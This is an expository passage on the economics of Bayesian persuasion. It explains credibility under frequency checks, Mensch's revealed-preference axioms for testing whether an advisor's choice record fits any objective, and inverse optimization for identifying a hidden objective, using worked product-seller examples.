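Sometimes people can count how often an advisor sends each message but can't match the messages to outcomes. Many universities publish their grade distributions, for instance, and the distribution of a rating agency's scores is public. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask which schemes an advisor would keep to when these frequencies are the only check. In their model, the advisor announces a scheme and can then reassign messages among states, provided that each message keeps its overall frequency. They call a scheme *credible* if no such reassignment would benefit the advisor, given how receivers respond.

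In one of Lin and Liu's examples, a used-car seller has the same numbers as in the product example and announces the same 3/7 scheme. The seller earns 2 for any car it sells, 1 for a good car it keeps and 0 for a bad car it keeps. After announcing the scheme, it can fail every good car and pass 600 bad ones. The count is still 600 passes and 400 fails, but the seller now keeps 300 good cars, and its average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5 per car. Buyers who foresee this won't buy, and Lin and Liu show that no credible scheme leads to any sales.

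A school with the same proportions of able and weak students has no such incentive. It earns 2 for placing an able student in a job and 1 for placing a weak one. To keep its grade distribution unchanged, it would have to fail one able student for each extra weak student it passed. It would lose 1 on each swap, so its best scheme is credible.

The general condition extends this idea from swaps to longer rotations. Take any list of states and actions $(\theta_1, a_1), \dots, (\theta_n, a_n)$ that occur together under the scheme, and shift the actions one place along, so that $\theta_1$ gets $a_2$, $\theta_2$ gets $a_3$ and so on, until $\theta_n$ gets $a_1$. The scheme is credible exactly when no such shift raises the advisor's total payoff $u_S$:

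$$u_S(\theta_1, a_2) + u_S(\theta_2, a_3) + \dots + u_S(\theta_n, a_1) \le u_S(\theta_1, a_1) + \dots + u_S(\theta_n, a_n).$$

Checking rotations is enough because any reassignment that preserves the frequencies either breaks down into rotations or can be approximated by them.

If the advisor cares only about sales, the two sides are always equal, so every scheme that receivers would follow is credible. The advisor in the original product example neither gains nor loses by recommending a bad product in place of a good one, so the count gives it no positive reason to keep to its scheme.

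Message counts are hard to use as evidence about a hidden objective because their value as evidence depends on that objective. A count of 60 percent may be reassuring if a seller wants only sales, but it is uninformative if the seller secretly wants to keep the good cars.

Message counts can also be useless where disclosure would help most. Lin and Liu study a market in which sellers know the quality of their cars and competing buyers do not, so some cars go unsold even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. A seller who could commit to a disclosure policy would reveal everything and sell every car. If buyers can check only the message counts, no credible disclosure earns the seller more than saying nothing would.

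### What the two checks catch

Suppose an advisor publishes the scheme that labels 60 percent of products "50 percent" and the rest "0 percent". The table applies both checks to four ways the advisor might actually behave, assuming a long record and a small tolerance.

| What the advisor does | Products labelled "50 percent" | Message count | Calibration error | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
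| Keeps to the scheme | 60% | Pass | 0 | Pass |
| Labels everything "50 percent" | 100% | Fail | 0.2 | Fail |
| Labels 600 bad products "50 percent" and the rest "0 percent" | 60% | Pass | 0.6 | Fail |
| Labels good products "100 percent" and bad ones "0 percent" | 0% | Fail | 0 | Pass |

The calibration test catches false probabilities, whatever the reason for them. Overclaiming benefits an advisor when receivers act only above a threshold, and the test limits overclaiming to its tolerance. The test often works on incomplete data. For example, an auditor who saw only the 600 bad products that customers had bought would still find that none of them was good, although half should have been according to the label.

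The message count detects any change in how often the advisor uses each label, including an improvement, as the last row shows. Neither check can distinguish the seller in the first row from the honest advisor with the faulty test, because both advisors would pass both checks.

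## Testing whether a record of choices fits any steering objective

The calibration test can't detect a seller who picks accurate labels that also boost sales. Another test looks at what the advisor gains. If the advisor steered as well as it could toward some objective, no other available scheme would have advanced that objective further. The auditor doesn't know the objective, but it can check whether the observed record would be the best available under any objective. If no such objective exists, the record did not come from an advisor that was steering as well as it could. Economists call this method *revealed preference* and developed it to study shoppers' choices.

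### What a shopper's receipts can refute

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread. In the first week, an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In the second week, an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. She spends 10 each week, but at that week's prices the other week's basket would have cost her only 8.

These two receipts show that she is not maximizing any fixed utility function that rises with the amount of food. If she were, she would strictly prefer the first basket, because in the first week she could have bought the second basket and spent the remaining 2 on more food. By the same reasoning, the second week implies the opposite preference.

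The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only evidence that purchases can give against maximization. According to his theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a consumer who maximizes a continuous and increasing utility function could have made the purchases if and only if the purchases contain no revealed-preference cycle with a strict step. The function must be increasing because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything, so no set of receipts could show that she was not maximizing utility.

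Swapping the two baskets between the weeks also leads to the contradiction. The shopper still gets both baskets, so her total utility stays the same, but she now has 2 left over each week. She could use that money to do better, so at least one of her original choices was not the best she could afford. The test for advisors uses a similar swap.

### The data the test needs

Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, extends the method to an advisor whose objective is unknown. The auditor needs three things:

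- the prior $\mu_0(\omega)$;
- the receivers' payoff $v(a, \omega)$ from each action $a$ in each state $\omega$;
- *state-dependent choice data*, which give the share $\sigma_A(a \mid \omega)$ of cases in state $\omega$ in which receivers with the menu $A$ chose action $a$. (A *menu* is the set of actions open to a receiver in a given decision.)

The auditor doesn't have to see the signals, or even know that there is an advisor. The choices themselves show what receivers must have believed, on average, when they took each action. This belief is the *revealed posterior*:

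$$\mu_{A,a}(\omega) = \frac{\sigma_A(a \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \sigma_A(a \mid \omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}.$$

For customers of the sales-maximizing advisor in the product example, the revealed posterior that a product is good is 0.5 for "buy" and 0 for "don't buy".

According to Mensch, the auditor has to observe the true state and needs many decisions from the same menu by people with the same preferences. Few records outside the laboratory are this detailed. In a laboratory the experimenter controls all of this, and Caplin and Dean (2014) collected such data in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* to study how people allocate their attention. Outside the laboratory, Mensch suggests using news websites, where a researcher could record how a company with a political slant selects, places and titles its stories, and which links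 each reader clicks.

The test applies only if the advisor's payoff from a given action in a given state is the same in every menu and each receiver's payoff does not depend on what other receivers do. The second condition excludes the drivers in the congestion example.

### Ruling out an advisor with nothing at stake

An advisor that is indifferent between all outcomes causes the same problem as the indifferent shopper. Every scheme is optimal for it, so it could have produced any record in which receivers act sensibly.

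Mensch excludes this case by assuming that the advisor gives information only when it strictly gains by doing so. Write $u(a, \omega)$ for the advisor's payoff, $\sigma_A(a)$ for the overall share of cases in which receivers choose $a$, and $a_0$ for the action they would take without advice. If the record shows that receivers learned anything, the advisor's objective must satisfy

$$\sum_{a} \sigma_A(a) \sum_\omega u(a, \omega)\,\mu_{A,a}(\omega) \;>\; \sum_\omega u(a_0, \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega).$$

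The left side is the advisor's average payoff from its scheme, and the right side is its payoff from silence. The assumption rules out little in theory, because Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that an advisor is indifferent between advising and silence only in knife-edge cases. But it does exclude some realistic advisors, such as a public weather service that gains nothing from its forecasts and issues them out of duty.

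### The receivers' side: No Improving Action Switches

The test consists of two axioms. The first, *No Improving Action Switches*, is about the receivers. For every action $a$ that they take in menu $A$, and every other action $b$ in that menu,

$$\sum_\omega v(a, \omega)\,\mu_{A,a}(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_\omega v(b, \omega)\,\mu_{A,a}(\omega).$$

In words, receivers could not have gained by taking $b$ instead every time they took $a$. The condition is often easy to check. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) applies it to laboratory data in which people had to choose which of two actions matched which of two states. There it requires only that each action occur at least as often with the state it matches as with the other.

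The customers of the sales-maximizing advisor barely satisfy the first axiom, because they break even on what they buy. Customers who believe a false promise and buy all 1,000 products violate it, because they would do better never to buy. A seller who makes such a promise to raise sales is certainly steering, but the record of its customers' choices fails the test. A failure of the first axiom therefore does not rule out steering. It means that the receivers are mistaken about something or the auditor has the wrong prior or payoffs for them.

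### The advisor's side: No Balanced Prior/Outer Point Signals

The second axiom is new in Mensch's paper, and the product example can illustrate it. Suppose an advisor recommends 270 of the 300 good products and 140 of the 700 bad ones, and customers buy what it recommends. About two thirds of their purchases turn out well, so the first axiom holds. Of the 590 products that go unsold, 30 are good.

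One batch of 100 unsold products contains all 30 of the good ones and 70 of the bad ones. It has the same mix as the whole market, and the advisor has in effect stayed silent about it. Under any objective for which the advisor's scheme beats silence on the whole market, the scheme would also beat silence on this batch, so the advisor could have gained by applying it a second time, to the batch. No such objective fits the record.

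Mensch's first example has a richer menu. There are two equally likely states, and $p$ is the receiver's posterior probability of the second.

| Action | Receiver's expected payoff | Advisor's expected payoff | Best for the receiver when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $1 - p$ | $0.3 - p$ | at most 0.2 |
| $b$ | $0.9 - 0.5p$ | $1.2 - 2p$ | between 0.2 and 0.6 |
| $c$ | $0.6$ | $2p - 0.8$ | between 0.6 and 0.8 |
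| $d$ | $-1 + 2p$ | $3p - 2.3$ | at least 0.8 |

Without advice, the posterior stays at 0.5 and the receiver takes $b$. Suppose the record shows action $b$ at a posterior of 0.4 and action $c$ at a posterior of 0.8. Since posteriors must average to the prior, the posterior is 0.4 in three quarters of cases and 0.8 in one quarter.

The auditor can refute every objective in two steps.

1. *Split the posterior of 0.4.* Replace it with 0.2 a third of the time and 0.5 two thirds of the time. These average to 0.4, and the receiver takes $b$ at both. Each action therefore occurs in each state exactly as often as before, and the advisor's average payoff is the same whatever its objective.
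2. *Look at the cases where the posterior is now 0.5.* They make up half of all cases, and in them the receiver has learned nothing. If the original scheme beats silence, the advisor can gain by running it in these cases too.

With the payoffs in the table, the advisor averages 0.5 from the original scheme and would get 0.2 from silence. Running the scheme again in the silent half raises the advisor's average to 0.65. Repeating the two steps over and over leads to the best available scheme, which has posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8 in equal shares and gives the advisor 0.8. But the refutation doesn't depend on the advisor's payoffs, so the auditor doesn't need to know them.

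To turn this into a general test, the auditor needs a finite list of rearrangements. Mensch uses a result by Lipnowski and Mathevet. The posteriors at which a given action is best for the receiver form a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 for action $b$. The advisor's expected payoff is linear within each region, so the advisor always has an optimal scheme that uses only corners. The corners depend on the receivers' payoffs, not on the advisor's objective. Let $P_{A,a}$ contain the corners of the region for action $a$ in menu $A$, together with the prior if $a$ is best at the prior and the record doesn't already show $a$ there.

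A rearrangement takes a quantity $r_A(a) \ge 0$ of each observed action out of each menu, and puts in quantities $t_A(a, p) \ge 0$ of each action at the posteriors $p$ in $P_{A,a}$. (Here $p$ and $\mu_{A,a}$ are lists of probabilities, one for each state.) The axiom *No Balanced Prior/Outer Point Signals* says that no rearrangement satisfies all three of these conditions:

$$\sum_A r_A(a)\,\mu_{A,a} = \sum_A \sum_{p \in P_{A,a}} t_A(a,p)\,p \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

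$$\sum_{a} r_A(a)\,\mu_{A,a} = \sum_{a} \sum_{p \in P_{A,a}} t_A(a,p)\,p \quad \text{for every menu } A,$$

$$\sum_A \sum_{a} t_A(a, \mu_0) > 0.$$

The first condition keeps the total frequency of each action in each state across all menus the same, so the advisor's total payoff cannot change. The second ensures that the posteriors in each menu still average to the prior. The third requires that some receivers now learn nothing in a menu where the record shows that everyone learned something.

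### Three menus that fit separately and fail together

The first condition adds up over menus, so a contradiction may appear only when the auditor combines them. In another of Mensch's examples, two states are equally likely, and a receiver who can choose any of the three actions prefers $a$ when $p$ is at most 1/3, $c$ when $p$ is at least 2/3, and $b$ in between. The table shows six cases from each of three menus, with the number of cases and the posterior for each action.

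| Menu | Record | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 3 of $a$ at 1/3; 3 of $c$ at 2/3 | 3 of $a$ at 0; 3 of $c$ at 1 |
| $a$, $b$ | 3 of $a$ at 0; 3 of $b$ at 1 | 3 of $a$ at 1/3; 2 of $b$ at 1/2; 1 of $b$ at 1 |
| $b$, $c$ | 3 of $b$ at 0; 3 of $c$ at 1 | 1 of $b$ at 0; 2 of $b$ at 1/2; 3 of $c$ at 2/3 |

Each menu's record passes the test on its own. The rearrangement moves the informative posteriors for $a$ and $c$ into the first menu and the vaguer ones into the other two. It also merges some cases of $b$ at posteriors 0 and 1 into cases at 1/2. Across the 18 cases, each action still occurs in each state as often as before, so the advisor's total payoff is the same.

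But receivers with only two actions now keep their prior beliefs in a third of cases, and an advisor that gains from persuasion could do strictly better in those menus. If the original schemes had been optimal in all three menus, the rearrangement would therefore have lowered the total. The total did not fall, so whatever the advisor's objective, at least one of the original schemes was suboptimal.

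### From the axioms to an objective

Mensch's main theorem is that a record fits an advisor who strictly gains from persuasion if and only if it satisfies both axioms. The rearrangements show that the axioms are necessary. To show that they are sufficient, he has to find an objective for every record that satisfies them.

He does this with a geometric test of optimality. For a given objective, a scheme is optimal in menu $A$ if there are numbers $\lambda_A(\omega)$, one for each state, such that

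$$\sum_\omega u(a, \omega)\,\mu_{A,a}(\omega) = \sum_\omega \lambda_A(\omega)\,\mu_{A,a}(\omega) \quad \text{for every action taken},$$

$$\sum_\omega u(a, \omega)\,p(\omega) \le \sum_\omega \lambda_A(\omega)\,p(\omega) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ in } A \text{ and } p \text{ in } P_{A,a}.$$

With two states, the numbers $\lambda_A$ define a straight line over the range of posteriors. The advisor's payoff touches the line at the posteriors it uses and never rises above it. For the seller who earns 1 per sale, the line is $2p$. It touches the payoff from "don't buy" at 0 and the payoff from "buy" at 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6, which is the seller's average payoff. If the seller stayed silent, it would earn 0. The requirement that the advisor strictly gains from persuasion means that, at the prior, the line must always be above the payoff from silence.

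These conditions are linear when the auditor treats both $u$ and $\lambda_A$ as unknowns, so Mensch applies *Farkas' lemma*. By this lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when suitable nonnegative multiples of the inequalities add up to a contradiction. Here the multiples are the quantities $r_A$ and $t_A$ in a balanced rearrangement. Therefore, if no objective fits the record, some balanced rearrangement proves it.

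The auditor can give the inequalities to a standard linear-programming solver. If the record passes, the solver returns one objective that fits, though there may be many others. If the record fails, the solver can return the rearrangement that proves it. Linear programs are quick to solve, but the number of corners can grow very fast with the number of states.

The auditor also doesn't have to guess what kind of objective the advisor has. Mensch contrasts his approach with that of Vatter, who studies quality scores for health insurance plans by assuming a functional form for the problem and estimating its parameters.

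### How little a single menu can refute

Mensch shows that with only one menu, the second axiom fails in just one case. This happens when receivers have learned something but still take the action they would have taken without it, at a posterior that could move further from the prior without changing their choice.

In the product example, customers who get no advice don't buy, so the record fails the test only if some of the unsold products are good. Any scheme that recommends every good product passes, as long as it recommends no more than 3/7 of the bad ones. For example, recommending every good product and 1/7 of the bad ones is neither the best scheme for sales nor the best for customers. The test still counts it as a fit, because it is optimal for an advisor whose only loss is 1 for each good product that goes unsold.

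The exact test is also very fragile. If one customer out of 1,000 absent-mindedly fails to buy a good product, the record of the sales-maximizing seller no longer fits any objective. A seller who knew about the test could produce the same result deliberately by not recommending one of the good products. It would also have to stop recommending one bad product to keep customers willing to buy, so it would lose two sales. Rejection by the exact test is therefore weak evidence that a seller is not steering. Mensch acknowledges that applications must allow for noise and notes that laboratory studies have done so by adding random errors to the choices.

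More menus make the test stronger because a single objective has to fit them all. Changes in the prior can do the same, and Mensch extends both axioms to records in which the prior varies.

### An advisor that cares only about actions

Auditors often suspect a narrower objective, such as a seller wanting sales whether or not the products are good. The advisor's payoff is then $u(a)$, which doesn't depend on the state, and economists say that the advisor has *transparent motives*.

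For such an advisor, a rearrangement leaves the total payoff unchanged as long as each action keeps its overall frequency. It no longer has to keep its frequency in each state. The first condition of the second axiom becomes

$$\sum_A r_A(a) = \sum_A \sum_{p \in P_{A,a}} t_A(a,p) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

More rearrangements qualify under this version of the axiom, so more records fail it. Mensch proves that a record fits an advisor with transparent motives if and only if it satisfies both this version and No Improving Action Switches.

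The stricter test can reject even full disclosure. Mensch's example has three equally likely states. Action $a$ always gives the receiver a payoff of 0. Action $b$ gives 2 in the second state and −3 in the others, and action $c$ gives 2 in the third state and −3 in the others. The receiver therefore takes $b$ or $c$ only if it is at least 60 percent sure of the matching state. Under full disclosure, the receiver takes each action in a third of cases.

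The advisor could produce the same frequencies of $a$, $b$ and $c$ while revealing less information. In one third of cases, it could leave the receiver with a posterior of 2/3 on the second state and 1/3 on the first, which is enough for the receiver to choose $b$. In another third, it could leave a posterior of 2/3 on the third state and 1/3 on the first, which is enough for $c$. In the remaining third, it could say nothing, and the receiver would choose $a$. If the advisor gains from persuasion at all, it could do better than stay silent in that last third, so full disclosure was not its best scheme.

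In the product example, the only informative record that passes the stricter test is the one in which customers buy all the good products and 3/7 of the bad ones. Any advisor that leaves buyers more than 50 percent confident could make the same number of sales with weaker recommendations, then make more sales from the products left over. But the honest advisor with the faulty test would still pass.

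### Receivers who choose what to learn

Choices can also vary with the state when there is no advisor. In models of *rational inattention*, people decide for themselves how much to find out by weighing the benefit against the time and effort it takes. An auditor who sees only actions and states has to consider this explanation too.

Caplin and Dean's test of it again uses No Improving Action Switches, but with a different second axiom. *No Improving Attention Cycles* requires that receivers could not have raised their total payoff by swapping what they learned between menus. A swap would have left the total cost of information unchanged, whatever that cost was, so if one would have raised their payoff, they did not choose well. The logic resembles that of the shopper's baskets, and *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that this axiom is a special case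 of the condition economists use to test consumer purchases.

Mensch gives an example of a record that fits persuasion but not inattention. Receivers face two menus, with a prior of 0.3 on one of two states. In the first menu, full information would raise their average payoff from 0 to 0.19, and the record shows that they learned everything. In the second, it would raise their payoff from 0 to 0.33, and the record shows that they learned nothing. If receivers chose what to learn, full information would have to cost them at most 0.19 given the first menu and at least 0.33 given the second, which is impossible. The record does fit an advisor that wants receivers to be well informed in the first menu and ignorant in the second.

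By contrast, no advisor who gains from persuasion would produce the record with posteriors of 0.4 and 0.8, but receivers would if they could move their posterior between 0.4 and 0.8 without effort and needed great effort to move it further.

A record of choices can fit both a steering objective and the customers' own research. If customers choose as though fully informed, the advisor may want them to choose well, or they may be able to inspect the products at no cost. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor has to look at the signals themselves. Mensch also proposes a version of the test in which the auditor observes the advisor's signaling scheme directly and checks whether it is optimal for some objective. This rules out the customers' own research as an explanation.

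### When the auditor cannot see the states

In many settings, the auditor can count actions but can't match them to states. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed Information*, give the example of an analyst who knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who would reoffend. They ask whether the counts fit a decision maker who learned something about the state and then acted optimally.

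With two states, the answer takes one line. Let $\nu(a)$ be the share of cases in which receivers take action $a$, and suppose that $a$ is best for them when their posterior lies between $\underline{\mu}(a)$ and $\overline{\mu}(a)$. Some information explains the counts if and only if the prior $\mu_0$ satisfies

$$\sum_a \nu(a)\,\underline{\mu}(a) \;\le\; \mu_0 \;\le\; \sum_a \nu(a)\,\overline{\mu}(a).$$

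In the product example, customers buy at posteriors from 0.5 to 1 and don't buy at posteriors from 0 to 0.5. With a prior of 0.3, the formula therefore allows any share of customers up to 60 percent to buy, which is the most the seller can achieve. A higher share would show that customers were misinformed or that the auditor had the wrong prior or payoffs.

The formula can also bound the prior when an auditor doesn't know it. If 60 percent of products sell and customers respond correctly to whatever they know, the auditor can conclude that between 30 and 80 percent of products are good. Doval and colleagues also obtain explicit conditions for three states. With four or more states, the same conditions are still necessary but may not be enough.

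Like No Improving Action Switches, this test shows only whether the choices fit some information, not why receivers had that information. Mensch describes testing the advisor's side without state-by-state data as an open problem.

An auditor can still use counts to refute a specific suspicion. Suppose the auditor knows the prior and suspects that a fully informed seller is maximizing sales. If that is right, 60 percent of products should sell. A figure of 45 percent would rule out such a seller, even though many kinds of information could produce it.

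### Testing what the advisor declares

An honest advisor also passes the search for any objective, which is the test's biggest limitation. An advisor that shares its receivers' interests has the objective $u = v$, which is one of those the test considers. If information helps receivers at all, this advisor strictly gains by disclosing everything, and economists would say it engages in Bayesian persuasion as much as the seller does. A pass therefore means that the record could have come from an advisor pursuing some objective well, and that objective may be the one it declared.

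To look for a hidden objective, the auditor can substitute the declared objective for the unknown $u$. The only unknowns left are the numbers $\lambda_A$, so the auditor can check each menu separately. The auditor also no longer needs to assume that the advisor strictly gains from persuasion, because fixing the objective already rules out indifference. Laboratory studies of persuasion are similar, since the experimenters know the advisor's payoffs.

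Suppose the sales-maximizing seller declares that it only wants customers to choose well. By that standard, a sale at posterior $p$ is worth $2p - 1$ and no sale is worth 0. The seller uses posteriors of 0 and 0.5, which are both worth 0, so the line through them is flat. But a sale at a posterior of 1 is worth 1, which is above the line, so the seller's choices don't fit its declared objective. The check also shows that a sincere advisor would have made customers certain about the good products.

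The table applies the tests to four records, assuming that the advisor knows which products are good.

| Products that customers buy | Some objective | Some objective that depends only on actions | Declared objective: customers' gain | Declared objective: sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good, no bad | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| All good, 3/7 of the bad | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| All good, 1/7 of the bad | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
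| 270 good, 140 bad | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The auditor can run such a test only if the declaration is precise enough to assign a payoff to every action in every state. "We help customers choose well" is precise enough only once someone decides, for example, how much a missed bargain counts against a bad purchase. If the declaration is vague, the advisor can choose the weights afterwards, and with one menu it could find weights that fit any of the first three records.

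The assumption about what the advisor knows matters even more. The honest advisor with the faulty test also leaves the second record. This advisor fails the test of customers' gain because that test compares the record with full disclosure of the true quality, which the advisor could not have provided. An auditor who knows what the advisor knew can correct for this by treating the faulty test's result, rather than the product's quality, as the state. The honest advisor then passes because it disclosed every result, while a seller who could see each product's quality still fails.

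## Which objective it is, and why the record may not say

A record that passes Mensch's test may fit many objectives. To determine which one the advisor has, an auditor needs the whole *identified set*, which contains every objective under which the observed record would be optimal.

Finding this set is a problem in *inverse optimization*, which starts from a decision and looks for objectives that would have made it the best choice under the constraints. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu's review *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes researchers using it to estimate travellers' preferences from the routes they choose and doctors' goals from the treatments they give.

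### Three things the advisor can do

In the product example, let $g$ be the advisor's gain when a customer buys a good product and $b$ its gain when a customer buys a bad one. Either number may be negative, and a product that nobody buys counts as 0. If customers buy $G$ good products and $B$ bad ones out of 1,000, the advisor's problem is to

$$\text{maximize } gG + bB \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le B \le G \le 300.$$

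$B$ can't exceed $G$ because customers follow a recommendation only if at least half of the recommended products are good. The advisor's problem is a linear program, and the possible pairs $(G, B)$ form a triangle. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, so, ties aside, the advisor's best scheme is one of only three.

| Advisor's gains | Best scheme | Good products bought | Bad products bought |
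|---|---|---|---|
| $g > 0$ and $b < 0$ | Full disclosure | 300 | 0 |
| $b > 0$ and $g + b > 0$ | All good products and 3/7 of the bad | 300 | 300 |
| $g < 0$ and $g + b < 0$ | No useful advice | 0 | 0 |

An advisor that cares only about its customers' gain has $g = 1$ and $b = -1$, so it discloses everything. A seller that earns a commission of 10 on every sale and loses 12 in refunds and complaints on every bad one has $g = 10$ and $b = -2$, so it also discloses everything. This seller doesn't care whether its customers do well, but its record matches the honest advisor's on every product. Any commission-driven advisor produces the same record as an honest one if its penalty for a bad sale exceeds its commission.

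The difference matters once circumstances change. If the penalty drops from 12 to 8, $b$ rises to 2 and the seller starts recommending 300 bad products. The auditor would have no warning, because a penalty of 10.01 and a penalty of 1,000 lead to the same advice.

The second row includes both the seller who wants as many sales as possible and an advisor with $g = -1$ and $b = 2$. The latter would rather keep its good products and sells them only because this helps it sell the bad ones.

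### Prices for good and bad products

The auditor can also derive these conditions from the supporting line that certifies a scheme as optimal. In *The Persuasion Duality*, Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019) interpret the line as a list of prices, one for each state, and compare the advisor to a producer whose raw materials are the states. Here, the producer has 300 good products and 700 bad ones. Each signal uses up some mix of the two and brings in some income.

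Suppose a wholesaler offers to buy all the producer's raw materials. To tempt the producer, it must set prices high enough that no signal earns more than its raw materials would sell for. The advisor's scheme is optimal if, at some such prices, every signal it uses earns exactly what its raw materials would sell for.

Consider the scheme that recommends all the good products and 3/7 of the bad.

1. "Don't buy" uses only bad products and earns nothing, so the price of a bad product is 0.
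2. "Buy" uses equal numbers of good and bad products and earns $(g + b)/2$ per product, so the price of a good product is $g + b$. For the seller who earns 1 per sale, this is 2, because each good product sells itself and lets the seller sell a bad one.
3. A signal that recommended only good products would earn $g$ for each, and its ingredients would fetch $g + b$. The prices therefore work only if $b$ is not negative.
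4. Silence about the whole market would earn nothing, and the average product would fetch $0.3(g + b)$. So $g + b$ can't be negative either.

*The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) uses a related analogy, in which the advisor is a consumer who buys posteriors. The paper's method is most useful when the advisor cares only about the expected state, such as the average quality of the recommended products on a scale from 0 to 100. The prices can then follow a convex curve instead of a straight line, so the auditor has more unknowns to fit.

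### Why the identified set is a cone

All these conditions are linear inequalities in the advisor's gains. If an objective satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of it, and if two objectives satisfy them, so does their sum. The objectives that satisfy the conditions therefore form a *convex cone*.

Mensch proves that the identified set has this form in general. The set also stays the same if the auditor adds the same constant to the advisor's payoff from every action in one state. The auditor therefore can't tell how strongly the advisor cares, or whether it would prefer the products to be good. These ambiguities matter little because they don't affect which scheme is best.

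The honest objective and the commission seller's objective both fit full disclosure, so every weighted average of them fits too. An auditor can't tell from this record whether commission has 1 percent of the weight or 99 percent. The auditor learns even less about the advisor's payoffs from actions that receivers never take. Mensch shows that an objective that fits will still fit if any of these payoffs is lowered by any amount.

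How much the auditor can learn depends on where the recorded solution is in the feasible set. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that the objectives that fit an observed solution of a linear program form a cone of full dimension exactly when the solution is a corner of that set. In the product example, each objective is a direction in the plane of $g$ and $b$. Of the 360 degrees of possible directions, 90 fit full disclosure and 135 fit the 3/7 scheme.

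A record on an edge of the triangle is much more informative. If customers buy every good product and 1/7 of the bad ones, the only objectives that fit have $b = 0$ and $g > 0$, and these all have the same direction. But an advisor with such an objective has no reason to prefer 1/7 to any other fraction up to 3/7, so the auditor can identify the objective precisely only if the advisor happens to produce a record like this one.

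### Choosing one objective from the set

A common way to get a single answer is to choose the objective in the set closest to an initial guess. Chan and colleagues credit Ahuja and Orlin with showing that the inverse of a linear program can itself be a linear program, so the calculation is easy. The auditor must also exclude the objective that is zero everywhere. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) does this by fixing the scale of the objective.

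The answer then depends heavily on the auditor's starting guess. Suppose the record shows the 3/7 scheme. An auditor who starts from the honest objective, with $g = 1$ and $b = -1$, gets $g = 1$ and $b = 0$, which describes an advisor indifferent to bad purchases. An auditor who starts from the objective of maximizing sales, with $g = b = 1$, gets that objective back unchanged. Both answers fit the record perfectly.

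Chan and colleagues also review methods for noisy data, which penalize a poor fit instead of requiring a perfect one. These can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the sales-maximizing seller leaves out one good product and one bad one, so customers buy 299 of each. Maximizing sales now misses a perfect fit by two sales out of 600. The only objectives that fit perfectly have $g = -b$ and $b > 0$, so the seller loses on each good sale what it gains on each bad one and earns nothing overall. An auditor who looked for the best fit would choose one of these implausible objectives over maximizing sales.

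Keeping every objective that nearly fits is safer, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) suggests for large problems. With a tolerance of two sales in 600, the auditor recovers almost exactly the same set of objectives as for the original 3/7 scheme.

The same paper points out that an auditor can sometimes answer a practical question even when they can't identify the objective. Every objective that fits the 3/7 scheme has $b \ge 0$. If the advisor knew which products were bad, the auditor can conclude that it lost nothing when customers bought them, without knowing whether it wanted commissions or an empty warehouse. But the auditor can't tell from a record of full disclosure whether the advisor would remain honest if refunds became cheaper.

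### What every possible menu would reveal

With enough menus, an auditor could identify the objective. Jakobsen (2024), in *Revealed Persuasion*, proves that the auditor can infer both the receivers' utility and the advisor's from the receivers' choices, without ever observing the advisor. He assumes that the choices come from persuasion and that both sides care only about outcomes, which may be lotteries.

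His method relies on bets that test whether the two sides rank a pair of outcomes the same way. Suppose a customer must choose one of two boxes. One is empty, and the other holds a product that is good with probability $r$. The advisor knows which box is empty, but the customer knows only that the left box is empty with probability 0.6.

If $r$ is below 1/2, the customer wants the empty box. An advisor that also wants this tells the customer which box is empty, and the customer always gets it. An advisor that wants the customer to get the product says nothing, because any useful hint would help the customer avoid it. The customer then chooses the left box and gets the empty one 60 percent of the time.

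The honest advisor agrees with the customer for every $r$. The commission seller with $g = 10$ and $b = -2$ gains from the product on average if

$$10r - 2(1 - r) > 0,$$

which means that $r$ is above 1/6. It therefore reveals the empty box when $r$ is below 1/6 and says nothing when $r$ is between 1/6 and 1/2. The point at which it goes silent gives the ratio of $b$ to $g$, which is −1/5.

In the original example, changing the prior or the customers' thresholds could not have separated these two advisors, because both want to sell all the good products and none of the bad ones. The boxes separate them because even the advisor is unsure of the product's quality.

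By repeating such comparisons for other pairs of lotteries, Jakobsen recovers the advisor's whole utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit. He considers four kinds of data about receivers:

- Their advance ranking of menus, or the overall frequency of each choice, identifies the prior and both utility functions.
- The frequency of each choice in each state, or just a list of the options that receivers sometimes choose, identifies both utility functions. It also identifies the prior, unless the two utility functions agree.

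The proof requires choices from every possible finite menu, and no auditor has that much data. Suppose the auditor tries only $r = 0.1$ and $r = 0.2$, and the seller reveals the empty box at $0.1$ but says nothing at $0.2$. If the auditor knows that the commission is 10, it can place the penalty between about 11.1 and 12.5. Trying more boxes would narrow this range, but any finite number would normally leave more than one possible penalty. The same is true in general, because if each observed scheme was strictly the best one for the advisor, each would still be the best after a small enough change in the advisor's objective.

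Finite data also make it harder to test whether the advisor is persuading at all. Mensch points out that a finite record might not directly violate any of Jakobsen's conditions but still be inconsistent with persuasion when the auditor combines several menus.

### Customers with an unknown threshold

The identified set also depends on what the auditor assumes about receivers. Suppose customers buy all 300 good products and 100 bad ones. If their threshold is 0.5, the advisor could have sold more, and only an advisor with $b = 0$ fits. If their threshold is 0.75, the advisor has sold as many products as it can, and the record fits a sales-maximizing seller.

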